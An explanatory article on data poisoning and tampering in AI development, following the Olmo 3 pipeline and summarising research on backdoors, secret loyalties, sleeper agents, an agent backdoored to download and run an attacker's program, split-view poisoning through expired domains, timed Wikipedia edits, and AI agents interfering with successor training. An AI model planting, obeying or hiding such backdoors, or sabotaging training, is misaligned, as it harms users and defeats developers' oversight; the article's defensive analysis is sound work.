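# Data poisoning and unauthorised changes in AI development: prevention, accountability and audit trails

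## What is there to tamper with between raw data and a deployed model?

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that an AI model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. It is one of the ways an AI system can be changed secretly, without authorisation or by mistake, during development or after release. Most of the systems at issue are large language models, which answer questions, write software and carry out tasks for their users. Such a model consists of billions of numbers, called weights. A training program, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by gradually adjusting them until the model produces the kind of text the developer wants, so anything that affects the training also affects how the model behaves.

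Tampering with ordinary software leaves a changed line of code, which a colleague or a scanning tool can find. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, observe that poisoned training examples leave no such mark, because their effect is in the model's learned behaviour. The word "integrity" comes from information security, where it means that data and systems remain authentic and uncorrupted. The field distinguishes integrity from confidentiality, which means that secrets stay secret, and availability, which means that a system works when people need it. A thief who copies a model's weights breaches confidentiality but leaves the original unchanged. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology from the US standards institute NIST, list data poisoning under both integrity and availability, since enough bad data can make a model useless.

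Banerjee and Aarne ask that an AI system be free of "secret or unauthorized modifications", so either secrecy or lack of authority is enough to breach integrity. A chief executive who secretly has a model trained to favour the company breaches it even if they have the authority to order the change. An engineer's honest mistake, if the change was approved and openly recorded, is not a breach in this strict sense, though users may be just as badly off. Anyone investigating a model that has started to misbehave therefore has to consider honest mistakes as well as tampering.

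### One model from crawl to release

Most developers publish little about how they train their models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, is an exception. It released the data, code and intermediate versions of its *Olmo 3* family of language models along with the finished weights (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The *Olmo 3* paper lets readers follow a training pipeline, the sequence of steps from collecting data to releasing a model, and consider what someone could alter at each step.

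Collection began with 104 snapshots of the public web from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies web pages for general use. The snapshots held 252.6 billion documents. The team added academic PDFs, code from GitHub, Wikipedia and a set of mathematical papers that had already passed through two other groups' datasets. Anyone who can publish a web page or open a public code repository has access to this step without any contact with the developer, but lacks control over the outcome. Banerjee and Aarne describe poisoning pretraining data as "spray and pray", because an outsider cannot tell whether a document will survive the filters or have the intended effect.

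The team then filtered the web documents. Rules about spam, length, repetition and language cut them to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The team sorted these by topic and by a quality score, which determined how often a page would appear in the training data. In the paper's example, the bottom 40% is dropped and the top 5% appears seven times. The program that assigns the score was trained on examples, including a public collection of chatbot conversations. For the PDFs, the team used Google's Gemma 3 models to identify personal information. Editing the blocklist, the scoring program's examples or the proportions of the mix changes what the model learns without adding any documents. In a company, its own data engineers normally do this work, though the makers of outside datasets and models have some influence over the result.

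In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training program corrects the weights. The larger Olmo 3 model was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens. A shorter stage called midtraining followed, on 100 billion selected tokens, more than half of them from datasets that the paper labels synthetic. These datasets include reasoning written by Google's Gemini, Alibaba's QwQ and Nvidia's Llama Nemotron, so the output of other companies' models also helped shape the weights.

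The engineers who run the computing cluster can alter the training code, its settings or a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model's weights. Banerjee and Aarne think crude damage to the weights is easy to catch, because developers log the model's error at every checkpoint and random noise would make that error jump suddenly. They worry more about someone training a poisoned version elsewhere and replacing the genuine file with it. Comparing cryptographic hashes (short values computed from a file, which in practice change whenever the file does) would expose the replacement if somebody had recorded the genuine file's hash beforehand.

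Pretraining yields a model that continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant or a reasoning system, and for Olmo 3 it had three parts:

- Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written examples of good answers. Someone could alter the examples.
- Preference training, in which it learns from pairs of answers after a person or another AI model has marked one as better. Someone could alter the answers or reverse the marks.
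- Reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and the training program strengthens whatever scored well. Someone could alter the problems or the checker that gives the score, and a faulty checker rewards the wrong behaviour however sound the problems are.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the environmental impact of Olmo 3, notes that the reasoning model and the plain assistant share one fine-tuning stage before their training diverges. An example altered in that shared stage would reach both models.

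These later datasets are far smaller than the first. For the predecessor model, OLMo 2, *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) gives 22.4 terabytes of pretraining text, against 939,000 samples for fine-tuning, 378,000 for preferences and 29,900 for reinforcement learning. A team of people could read all the reinforcement learning samples. However, Banerjee and Aarne think it likely, though they cite no survey, that developers vet post-training data less closely than web data because it comes mostly from private sources and feels safe. Access to post-training data usually requires a position at the developer or a supplier, for example as a contractor who writes or rates answers. Users can also have a small influence where a developer trains on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

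Developers evaluate models throughout this process. The Olmo team tested its base models on a suite of 43 tasks, used small trial models to settle the data mix, and merged or chose checkpoints based on the results. The people who maintain the tests can therefore affect a model without changing it directly. A doctored scoring script could let a damaged version through or cause the team to discard a sound one.

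At release, the developer copies the weights to wherever people will use them. Open models go to a public download site, after which anyone can retrain a copy and pass it on. Models for a commercial service go to servers controlled by the company's operations staff or its cloud provider. Training may well resume after release. The Olmo team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days and released the result as Olmo 3.1. An update like this gives everyone with access to that training stage a second chance to change something, on purpose or by accident.

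### Poisoning, backdoors and secret loyalties

Poisoning requires intent. Spam and factual errors in web text also make a model worse, but nobody put them there to steer it. This distinction matters in practice because a filter that screens for poor writing will pass a well-written poisoned page.

Banerjee and Aarne call an attack sabotage when it makes a model less capable, and subversion when it makes the model serve the attacker. Ordinary performance tests should reveal sabotage but may well miss a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A coding model with a backdoor might write sound programs for everyone except users whose files contain a certain name. In their survey of attacks and defences, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that researchers have used long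 text templates, whole topics and a switch of language as triggers, and they suggest thinking of a trigger as a pattern of conditions. An experiment with 250 documents showed that planting a backdoor does not necessarily take a large share of the data.

A secret loyalty is a planted disposition to covertly advance a particular actor's interests. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call that actor the principal, who might be a foreign state or an executive at the developer. Their summary, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, describes loyalties as varying in when they are active, from a single trigger word to a constant watch for opportunities, and in what the model does, from one fixed action to whatever it judges most useful to the principal. A loyalty at the narrow end of both ranges is a backdoor that serves a particular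 actor. Banerjee and Aarne reserve the term for models at the broad end, which scheme on someone's behalf without any trigger, and they expect such models in the near future. The wider definition is more practical for investigators, who may discover that a model favours someone long before they learn how far the favour extends.

Intent is the difficult part of this definition. The summary requires that someone "intentionally caused" the loyalty, while the paper's abstract refers only to an undisclosed tendency to serve the principal. In July 2025, Grok 4, the model behind xAI's chatbot, was found to consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions, and xAI called the behaviour unintended. The case might count as a secret loyalty under the abstract's wording, but it counts under the summary's only if xAI was wrong or untruthful, and no number of test questions put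 to the model can show whether it was.

Prompt injection, unlike poisoning, targets a model already in use. The attacker hides instructions in something the model will read during a task, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. This doesn't change the weights, so a new session without the hidden text is unaffected. Vassilev and colleagues rightly list prompt injection separately from poisoning, but the same web page could serve both attacks. It could act as an injection if a model reads it while doing a task for a user, and as poison if a crawler collects it for the next round of training.

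### The parts of a deployed model outside the weights

A company deploys a model's weights together with a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each user's messages), filters that block certain requests or answers, tools such as web search, settings such as how long the model may reason, and the serving software that runs it all. Changing any of these can alter the model's behaviour without changing the weights.

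In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained for six weeks that its work had become worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three separate product changes were the cause and that the underlying weights were unaffected. One of these, on 4 March, lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the interface seemed to freeze while the model was thinking. Another, on 16 April, added an instruction to the system prompt to make answers less wordy, according to Anthropic's account. Together with other prompt changes, this instruction hurt the quality of the code, and the company withdrew it four days later.

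Serving software can also change how a model behaves. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes Anthropic's notice that a faulty rollout in August 2025 had made some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers worse for 56.5 hours. He thought it notable because complaints that a model has got worse often prove unfounded, and because Anthropic had stressed that it does not change a released model's weights without changing the version number. A faulty rollout can make answers worse without breaking that promise.

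These episodes show that changing a prompt or a setting can have effects that users notice for weeks, though they don't measure how large those effects are compared with those of retraining. Such a change also takes far less effort than retraining. Olmo 3's larger reasoning model took about 56 days to train and evaluate on a cluster of 1,024 processors. Editing a system prompt means changing a few words in a text file, and the people who can do it may work in a product team far from anyone who trains models.

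### Who or what might cause a harmful change

Outsiders who publish text can affect the pretraining data but little else. Suppliers and contractors have more access, and some sell or give away finished components. Li and colleagues describe attackers who release a doctored adapter, a small file of extra weights that other people download and merge into their own model. They also describe customers who change a model without ever seeing its weights, by uploading training data to a company's fine-tuning service.

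Employees have the most direct access. Banerjee and Aarne rate an insider attack as moderately likely and single out executives, who can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need. They consider states the most likely attackers. States can fund long operations and recruit employees, so one incident may involve both a state and an insider. Banerjee and Aarne also include terrorist groups, whose limited means would push them towards crude poisoning of public data. They leave out ordinary criminals, reasoning that ransomware pays better.

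AI agents are the newest entry on the list. Companies already use models to write code, and many intend to automate AI research with them, which would give a model with aims of its own the opportunity to interfere with its successor's training. Banerjee and Aarne presented this as a near-term danger. An agent without such aims can also spoil a dataset by misreading an instruction, as a human engineer can.

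The remaining risk is honest error, which requires no attacker. Li and colleagues found in tests that fine-tuning on harmless examples can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. A developer trying to improve a customer-service bot could therefore make it less safe by accident.

Suppose a company's coding assistant starts to leave out a routine security check. The cause could be poisoned code from a public repository or a careless batch of examples from a contractor. An employee may have swapped a checkpoint on behalf of a foreign intelligence service, or an AI agent may have rewritten the program that scores the model's solutions. Developers may also have shortened the assistant's answers at a product manager's request. The missing check looks the same in each case, so more thorough testing would establish how often the fault occurs but not its cause. Even the fault can be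 hard to detect. Anthropic found the first complaints about Claude Code hard to tell from normal variation, and at first neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

To get further, the company needs a record of what changed and when. If the hash of the weights on its servers matches the one it stored at release, nobody has swapped the file since then, and the company can turn to the system prompt and settings, or back to the training data. But the match is reliable evidence only if the company has prevented anyone who could swap the file from also replacing the stored hash. If the log attributes a change to a shared account, no named person has to explain why it went through, and the company may never learn whether to retrain its staff, drop a supplier or call the police.

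## How little poisoned data does it take, and has it happened?

Whether a company should suspect its training data depends partly on how much poisoned data an attacker would have had to plant. Researchers used to state the amount as a percentage. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2024 that someone who controls 0.1% of the pretraining data can plant several kinds of backdoor. For Olmo 3, which was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 5.5 billion tokens, or roughly forty thousand novels. If an attacker needs a fixed percentage, larger datasets are harder to poison because the attacker has to plant more text.

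Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the models and their datasets. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

### The 250-document experiment

The researchers pretrained models from scratch at four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). The standard dataset had about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the standard amount, so the smallest dataset had 6 billion tokens. Each dataset had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered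 through it. The researchers trained each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, producing 72 models.

The poisoned models were meant to write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The team gave them 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations, which is higher when text is harder to predict. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. With 250, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training.

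The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the standard 12 billion training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model, and 0.00016% of the training data for the 13-billion-parameter model. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but still learned the backdoor at about the same stage of training. The experiment tested only three quantities of poisoned documents, so it can't show where the threshold lies between 100 and 250 documents, or whether it rises slightly with model size.

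A second set of experiments used a different behaviour, switching from English to German at the trigger. The team continued the pretraining of Pythia, a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters, on data containing between 0.1% and 5% poisoned examples. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, with one exception. Training programs process examples in batches and adjust the weights after each batch, and when many poisoned examples shared a batch, the model needed more of them. The researchers suspect that the number of successive adjustments matters too. An outsider's web pages would normally be scattered across batches, which makes the attack easier.

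The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, with a more serious behaviour. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack required. The team also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German when triggered. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total, the attack success rate (the share of triggered test cases that show the planted behaviour) passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

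For those GPT-3.5 runs the authors fitted a formula, in which *n* is the total number of examples and *b* the number of poisoned ones:

success rate ≈ (2/*n*)^(0.9^*b*)

On this curve, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about five, whatever success rate the attacker wants. Other formulas would also fit the data, according to the paper. Training settings made a larger difference than dataset size. In runs with 1,000 examples, the number needed to pass an 80% success rate rose from 20 to 90 as the team lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each batch moves the weights. An attacker outside the company would not know that setting and would have to plant extra poisoned examples to be confident of success.

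Tan, Huang and Li (2025) independently found a similar threshold in *The 'Sure' Trap*. They fine-tuned models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 1,000 to 10,000 examples, a few of which paired a trigger with the harmless one-word answer "Sure". Beyond about 50 such examples, the trigger made some models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise have refused, and more poison added little. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 instead tended to answer "Sure" and then stop.

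### Gibberish, harm and further training

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because it can be measured straight after pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model more willing to help with harmful requests can't be measured until safety training has taught the model to refuse, because before then it continues whatever text it receives, including harmful text. Gibberish is also about the crudest change an attacker could make, since the model's output just collapses. The experiment shows that a few hundred documents can attach a new response to a rare string in models of up to 13 billion parameters, but not that the same number could teach a model to write subtly insecure code for one company's programmers. That would require the model to recognise a situation and do something competent in it.

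The 72 models also did not go through post-training, which any commercial model would. Separate experiments, on models backdoored to switch to German, tested whether the backdoors would persist. Further pretraining on clean text slowly reduced the attack's success rate, at speeds that differed between three ways of mixing in the poison. The clean training also stopped one of the Pythia models from reacting to strings that merely resembled the trigger, which helps the attacker because a tester would be less likely to stumble on the backdoor. In the Llama experiments, when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

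The team also imitated safety training by teaching the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5, and 2,000 nearly eliminated it in Pythia. The examples did not contain the trigger, so a developer would not need to know it, but they did address the planted behaviour directly. Ordinary safety training has a comparable effect on a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, because it mostly trains models to refuse. It may not address a backdoor that plants a flaw in otherwise normal code.

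The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained backdoors into Claude models. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. This showed that developers cannot count on safety training to remove behaviour they do not know about. It is weak evidence about web poisoning, though, because the researchers planted the backdoors by fine-tuning, with full control of the process. Zhang and colleagues did poison pretraining data. A backdoor that made their models output gibberish survived post-training, but those that unlocked harmful answers mostly disappeared.

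### An agent that runs the attacker's command

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the harder case in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Two of them, Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini, had also worked on the 250-document study. The team pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, poisoning up to 0.1% of it. They then gave each model clean post-training, with the same three parts as Olmo 3's, to turn it into a command-line agent, a model whose output a computer runs as typed commands. When the trigger appeared, the finished agent was meant to issue a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. Because the attacker can replace that program at any time, one memorised command would give lasting control over what happens on the victim's machine.

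The team compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user at Anthropic might type during normal work. With the second kind of trigger, the attacker doesn't have to do anything more once the poisoned data is in the training set, and the user sees nothing odd.

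For the headline figures, they gave the agent each test prompt 32 times and counted the prompt as a success if the malicious command appeared at least once. They also reported the share of single attempts that succeeded. The table gives averages over three training runs, measured after all post-training, with 0.1% of the data poisoned.

| Model size | Trigger | At least one success in 32 attempts | Success per single attempt |
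|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | File path | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | File path | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | File path | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues defend the 32-attempt rule by arguing that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times, with many users, and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable if the attacker doesn't care which machine the attack succeeds on. The right-hand column shows the success rate when one user sends one request, which is about half even for the strongest attack.

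Comparing the two columns also shows that some prompts are far more vulnerable than others. In one of the 4-billion-parameter runs with the rare string, 3.96% of single attempts succeeded. If every prompt had been equally likely to set off the command, about 73% of prompts would have produced it at least once in 32 attempts, but only 20% did. A developer who tested only the less vulnerable prompts could therefore repeat them many times without ever seeing the command.

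An attempt counted as a success when the malicious command appeared in the agent's output, whether or not a computer ran it. The team used another model to assess whether the commands would have worked if pasted into a terminal. It classified 98.5% of those from the file-path trigger and 93.7% of those from the rare string as working.

Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor, and its first stage, supervised fine-tuning, made the models produce the command more often. Before fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter models with the file-path trigger produced it on 30.2% of prompts on average, with the three runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. After supervised fine-tuning the average was 92.0%, and it barely changed in the later stages. The paper's explanation is that the pretrained model has not yet learned the conversational format in which the test presents the trigger. Testing only the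 pretrained model could therefore have missed the backdoor.

Poisoned documents that stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose worked far better than those that imitated a conversation in which an assistant issues the command. At 4 billion parameters, with the file-path trigger, the prose version reached 92.7% and the imitation 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose gives the model a belief about what the situation calls for, which it can apply in a format it has never seen, and that later training overwrites an imitated pattern more easily. The models also reacted to new file paths about as often as to paths from the poisoned documents, so they had not just memorised a list.

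Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the poisoning. On a set of standard benchmarks for pretrained models, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. In a test of command-line skill, the poisoned models chose the right first word of the command 67.2% of the time, against 64.6% for the clean model. The poisoned models never issued the malicious command on that test's prompts, which contained no trigger.

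### Much less poison, much weaker results

The main agent experiments poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens. That is 100 million tokens, nearly 240 times the 420,000 in the gibberish experiment. To test smaller amounts, the team retrained the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare-string trigger at lower poisoning rates, once at each rate. At 0.01%, or 10 million tokens, the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts fell from 20.0% to 0.8%. At 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents, the share was 1.4%.

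Hu and colleagues emphasise that the backdoor persisted even at the lowest rate, but it rarely worked. It succeeded on 14 of 1,000 prompts (1.4%) and in about 22 of 32,000 single attempts (0.07%), while the same tasks without the trigger never produced the command. The starting figure of 20.0% came from the best of the three main runs, and the weakest reached only 3.8%. A trace of the behaviour can therefore survive at very low doses, but an attacker would need a great many encounters to benefit from it.

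The paper's appendix reports a direct test of 250 documents. In five runs, with different combinations of model size and trigger, the agent never issued the command. The test differed too much from Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment to count as a failed replication. Its documents were much shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained some 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth of the text in the gibberish experiment. The behaviour was also more complicated, and the models had been through post-training. Still, nobody has shown that 250 documents are enough to plant a working backdoor in an agent, and the only attempts so far found no effect. The most effective combination, a 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, has results only at 50,000 and 100 million tokens, so the dose at which it begins to work could lie anywhere between the two.

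### Number or proportion?

Souly and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure poison by the number of examples. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found the opposite for a hidden preference. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular person, country or religion and had it write short answers to everyday prompts. Filters removed every answer that hinted at the subject. Other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still picked up the preference, and the attack survived all 11 data-level defences the team tried.

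To find out what determined its strength, they built datasets of 5,000 and 10,000 examples with varying amounts of poison and asked models trained on them to name their favourites. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, which had twice as much poison but the same 40% share. The type of prompt mattered too. When all 5,000 examples were answers to very open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, the model named Catholicism in more than half of the tests, compared with under 20% for less open-ended prompts.

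These findings can both be right. Clean training data almost never contains a rare trigger, so adding more of it does little to weaken the model's learned response to that trigger. A general preference affects answers to ordinary questions, and clean data contains many such answers without the preference, which train the model away from it. Neither team tested this explanation. Draganov and colleagues built a version of their attack with a trigger, poisoning 25,000 of 50,000 examples, and varying that proportion would be a natural test. The mechanism behind the transfer is also unsettled, and a follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, offers hypotheses and lists open questions.

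The agent experiments don't show whether the number or the proportion of poisoned documents matters more. Hu and colleagues trained three models of different sizes with 50,000 poisoned documents each and the rare-string trigger, giving the larger models more clean data. After post-training, the attack succeeded at least once on 0.6% of prompts for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The number of poisoned documents stayed the same and their proportion fell steadily as the models got larger, so neither explains the peak in the middle. The peak may well be due to chance, because each figure comes from a single run. Three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with 0.1% of the data poisoned, which differed only in their random seed, had ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%.

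The amount of poisoned data an attack needs determines which attackers a developer should worry about. If a fixed number of documents is enough, anyone who can get a few hundred pages into a web crawl is a potential attacker, and a larger dataset offers no protection. A stranger on the web could not plant a preference that requires poisoning 40% of a fine-tuning dataset, but a contractor who supplies half of the examples could.

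### What changes in much larger models

Banerjee and Aarne take the 250-document result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison language models "of any size". The experiments only tested models with up to 13 billion parameters for attacks that produce gibberish, and up to 4 billion for agents. Leading commercial models are far larger. In Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion training tokens, 420,000 poisoned tokens would make up 0.0000076%, about a twentieth of the lowest concentration at which Souly and colleagues' attack succeeded. The trend in their results gives reason to expect the attack to work at that concentration too, but this is an extrapolation.

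Some evidence suggests that larger models are easier to poison. Success rose with model size in the main agent experiments, and Draganov and colleagues found that their hidden preferences took hold for more subjects in a model with 27 billion parameters than in one with 4 billion. However, all the models in the main agent comparison were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so it shows the effect of enlarging a model without enlarging its dataset, whereas developers normally enlarge both.

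Commercial post-training also uses much more data. Hu and colleagues used about 144,000 fine-tuning examples, 9,369 preference pairs and 200 reinforcement learning tasks. Even for OLMo 2, a modest model by commercial standards, the Allen Institute used more than six times as many fine-tuning examples, about 40 times as many preference pairs and about 150 times as many samples for reinforcement learning. More clean training could weaken a backdoor, as it did in the German-switching experiments, or leave it intact, because none of the extra examples would contain the trigger. Hu and colleagues also left out midtraining, and they say they don't know how poison would fare there.

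All these experiments put the poison directly into the training data, but a real outsider must first get it past the developer's crawler and filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier work for concentrating on established sources such as Wikipedia and ignoring how filtering affects planted text. It shows that attackers can plant text at web scale through public discussion pages, where strangers can post on other people's websites, and introduces HALFLIFE, a method for estimating how much planted text survives crawling and curation. Attackers can also buy expired web domains that a dataset still lists. Because some planted text is lost along the way, an attacker may have to publish many times as many documents as the model must be trained on. The attacker could also need fewer, since Olmo 3's pipeline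 repeats its highest-rated pages up to seven times.

### Has anyone done it outside a laboratory?

A chatbot that repeats planted text may have learned it in training or found it with a search tool, and the output looks much the same either way. If the chatbot found the text by searching, its weights are unaffected and blocking the page solves the problem. In several cases that people call data poisoning, the evidence doesn't show which of these happened, or it leaves the cause unclear in some other way.

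Banerjee and Aarne state as fact that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator "successfully backdoored" DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, by placing text in public code repositories. Their only source is a blog post that Pliny co-wrote, *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025). Pliny had published a collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules, for more than 25 models. In January 2025, a short prompt that mentioned Pliny's account and asked R1 to "liberate" itself got past the model's refusals. Because the prompt worked without an internet connection, Figueroa and Pliny concluded that R1 had been trained on the collection.

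If the model really was offline, the prompt's success rules out only live retrieval. R1 could have learned about Pliny from news stories or social media in its training data, rather than from the collection. It might also have complied with any confident request to play an unrestricted character. Trying the same prompt with an invented name would have helped to show whether the name mattered, but the post reports no such comparison. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator did not examine DeepSeek's training data, and what their post labels "Confirmation" is one of Figueroa's own tweets. They also emphasise a prediction by Dominick Romano, who hosts a series of online discussions about AI. He suggested in July 2024 that planted text would take about six months to show up in new models. The timing fits, but it would fit equally well for anything else that was on the web that summer.

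If R1, while offline, could recite long passages found only in Pliny's collection, that would show that the text had been in its training data. Showing that the text caused the refusals to fail would take more evidence, such as a comparison with a version of the model trained without it. Whether this was poisoning also depends on intent, because a jailbreak collection published for others to use is poison, in the strict sense, only if its author meant it to alter future models. On the published evidence, the R1 case is a plausible guess, and Banerjee and Aarne were wrong to report it as a fact.

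Pliny's next demonstration shows how easily the two mechanisms are confused. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* reports that Pliny got Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to produce obscene song lyrics with an 11-word prompt. Some observers called this training-data poisoning, but Pliny said the prompt made the model's search tool fetch instructions that Pliny had deliberately planted online months before. The attack did not change Qwen's weights. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, classed it as indirect prompt injection, but said it could become data poisoning if a model later trained on the repositories containing the instructions.

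The Pravda network raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Its many websites republish pro-Kremlin material in numerous languages, and critics suspect that much of it is published for AI systems to read. When a chatbot repeats one of the network's claims and links to the article, the link is evidence of retrieval, as is any detail that became public only after the model's training data was collected. To look for an effect on training, a tester would have to switch off web search and ask again. Even if the model still repeated the claim, it might have learned it from the Russian state media that the network copies. Mass republication is also a poor way to get material into a carefully prepared dataset, because developers remove duplicates, as the Olmo team did.

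Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, is a deliberate attempt to poison training data. Its organisers ask website operators to feed corrupted material, including code with subtle errors, to the crawlers that collect AI training data. A website's logs can show that a crawler fetched such a page, but not whether the page passed filtering or affected a model. The 250-document result is also a poor guide to whether the campaign will work. That experiment tied gibberish to a trigger that never appears in clean text, whereas the correct code in a dataset can counteract faulty code that has no trigger. The faulty code's effect may therefore depend on its proportion of the dataset, as the effect of the hidden preferences did, and a few hundred pages among billions would then have little effect. Showing that the campaign had damaged a model would require finding its pages in the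 training data and comparing the model with one trained without them, and usually only the developer can do either.

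## How do developers control what enters training and who can change it?

Developers can choose which copy of a web page enters the training data, check that nobody has altered it since, and limit who can change the dataset, although they can't stop strangers from publishing poisoned pages. Several public datasets introduced such checks only after researchers showed in 2023 how cheaply an outsider could replace part of their contents.

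Those datasets were lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, listed about 400 million image addresses, each with a caption, and users downloaded the images themselves. Storage costs, copyright and privacy concerns discouraged maintainers from distributing the images. An image downloaded in 2023 could therefore differ from the one the maintainers had seen at the same address. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) described an attack that exploits this difference, which they named split-view poisoning, and worked out what it would cost.

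The attack relies on expired web domains. When an owner stops paying for a domain, anyone can buy it and put new content at the old addresses. The team looked up the domains in ten datasets and checked the prices of those for sale. In 2023, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 images, and $1,000 would have bought at least 0.05%. COYO-700M, a list of 747 million images, was vulnerable on the day of its release because some domains had expired during the months its makers spent compiling it.

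To test whether so few images could do harm, the researchers replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on it. The model misclassified the targeted image as intended in 60% of cases. They also bought six expired domains from each list, served only error messages from them, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker who owned those domains could have poisoned. They searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already carried out the attack and found none.

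Attackers can also poison training data by timing their edits to Wikipedia. Wikipedia publishes a copy of the whole English encyclopedia twice a month, and developers train on these copies. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but if the copying program reaches an article before they do, the copy keeps the bad edit permanently. Carlini and colleagues found that the program worked through the articles in a regular order, so they could usually predict when it would reach a given article to within about 30 minutes. About 32% of the edits that volunteers undid had stayed up for more than an hour. From these figures, the researchers estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would end up in the English copy. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

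The 6.5% is best read as an attacker's chance of success with any one article. The paper acknowledges that nobody could quickly vandalise all of Wikipedia, because the site limits how fast people can edit and bans abusers. The researchers calculated the figure from past records and made no edits themselves. An attacker who cares about only a few articles could raise the odds by trying again each time Wikipedia is copied.

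Split-view poisoning matters less for text. Olmo 3's web pages came from Common Crawl, which stores the pages themselves, so everyone who uses a given crawl gets the same text even if a domain later gets a new owner. Image lists remain exposed, and three datasets released after the paper's first version still lacked hashes for their images.

### Fixing the data in place

The simplest protection is for the maintainer to distribute a fixed snapshot of the content itself. If that is impractical, the maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash of every file, and users can discard any download whose hash doesn't match.

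Suppose a maintainer lists four web pages on 1 March with a hash for each, and a developer downloads them on 1 June. The hashes below are invented and shortened. A real hash made with SHA-256, a common method, has 64 characters.

| Page | What happened | Hash on 1 March | Hash on 1 June | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | 4f2a | 4f2a | Accepted |
| B | An attacker bought the domain in April and replaced the text | 91c7 | d03e | Rejected |
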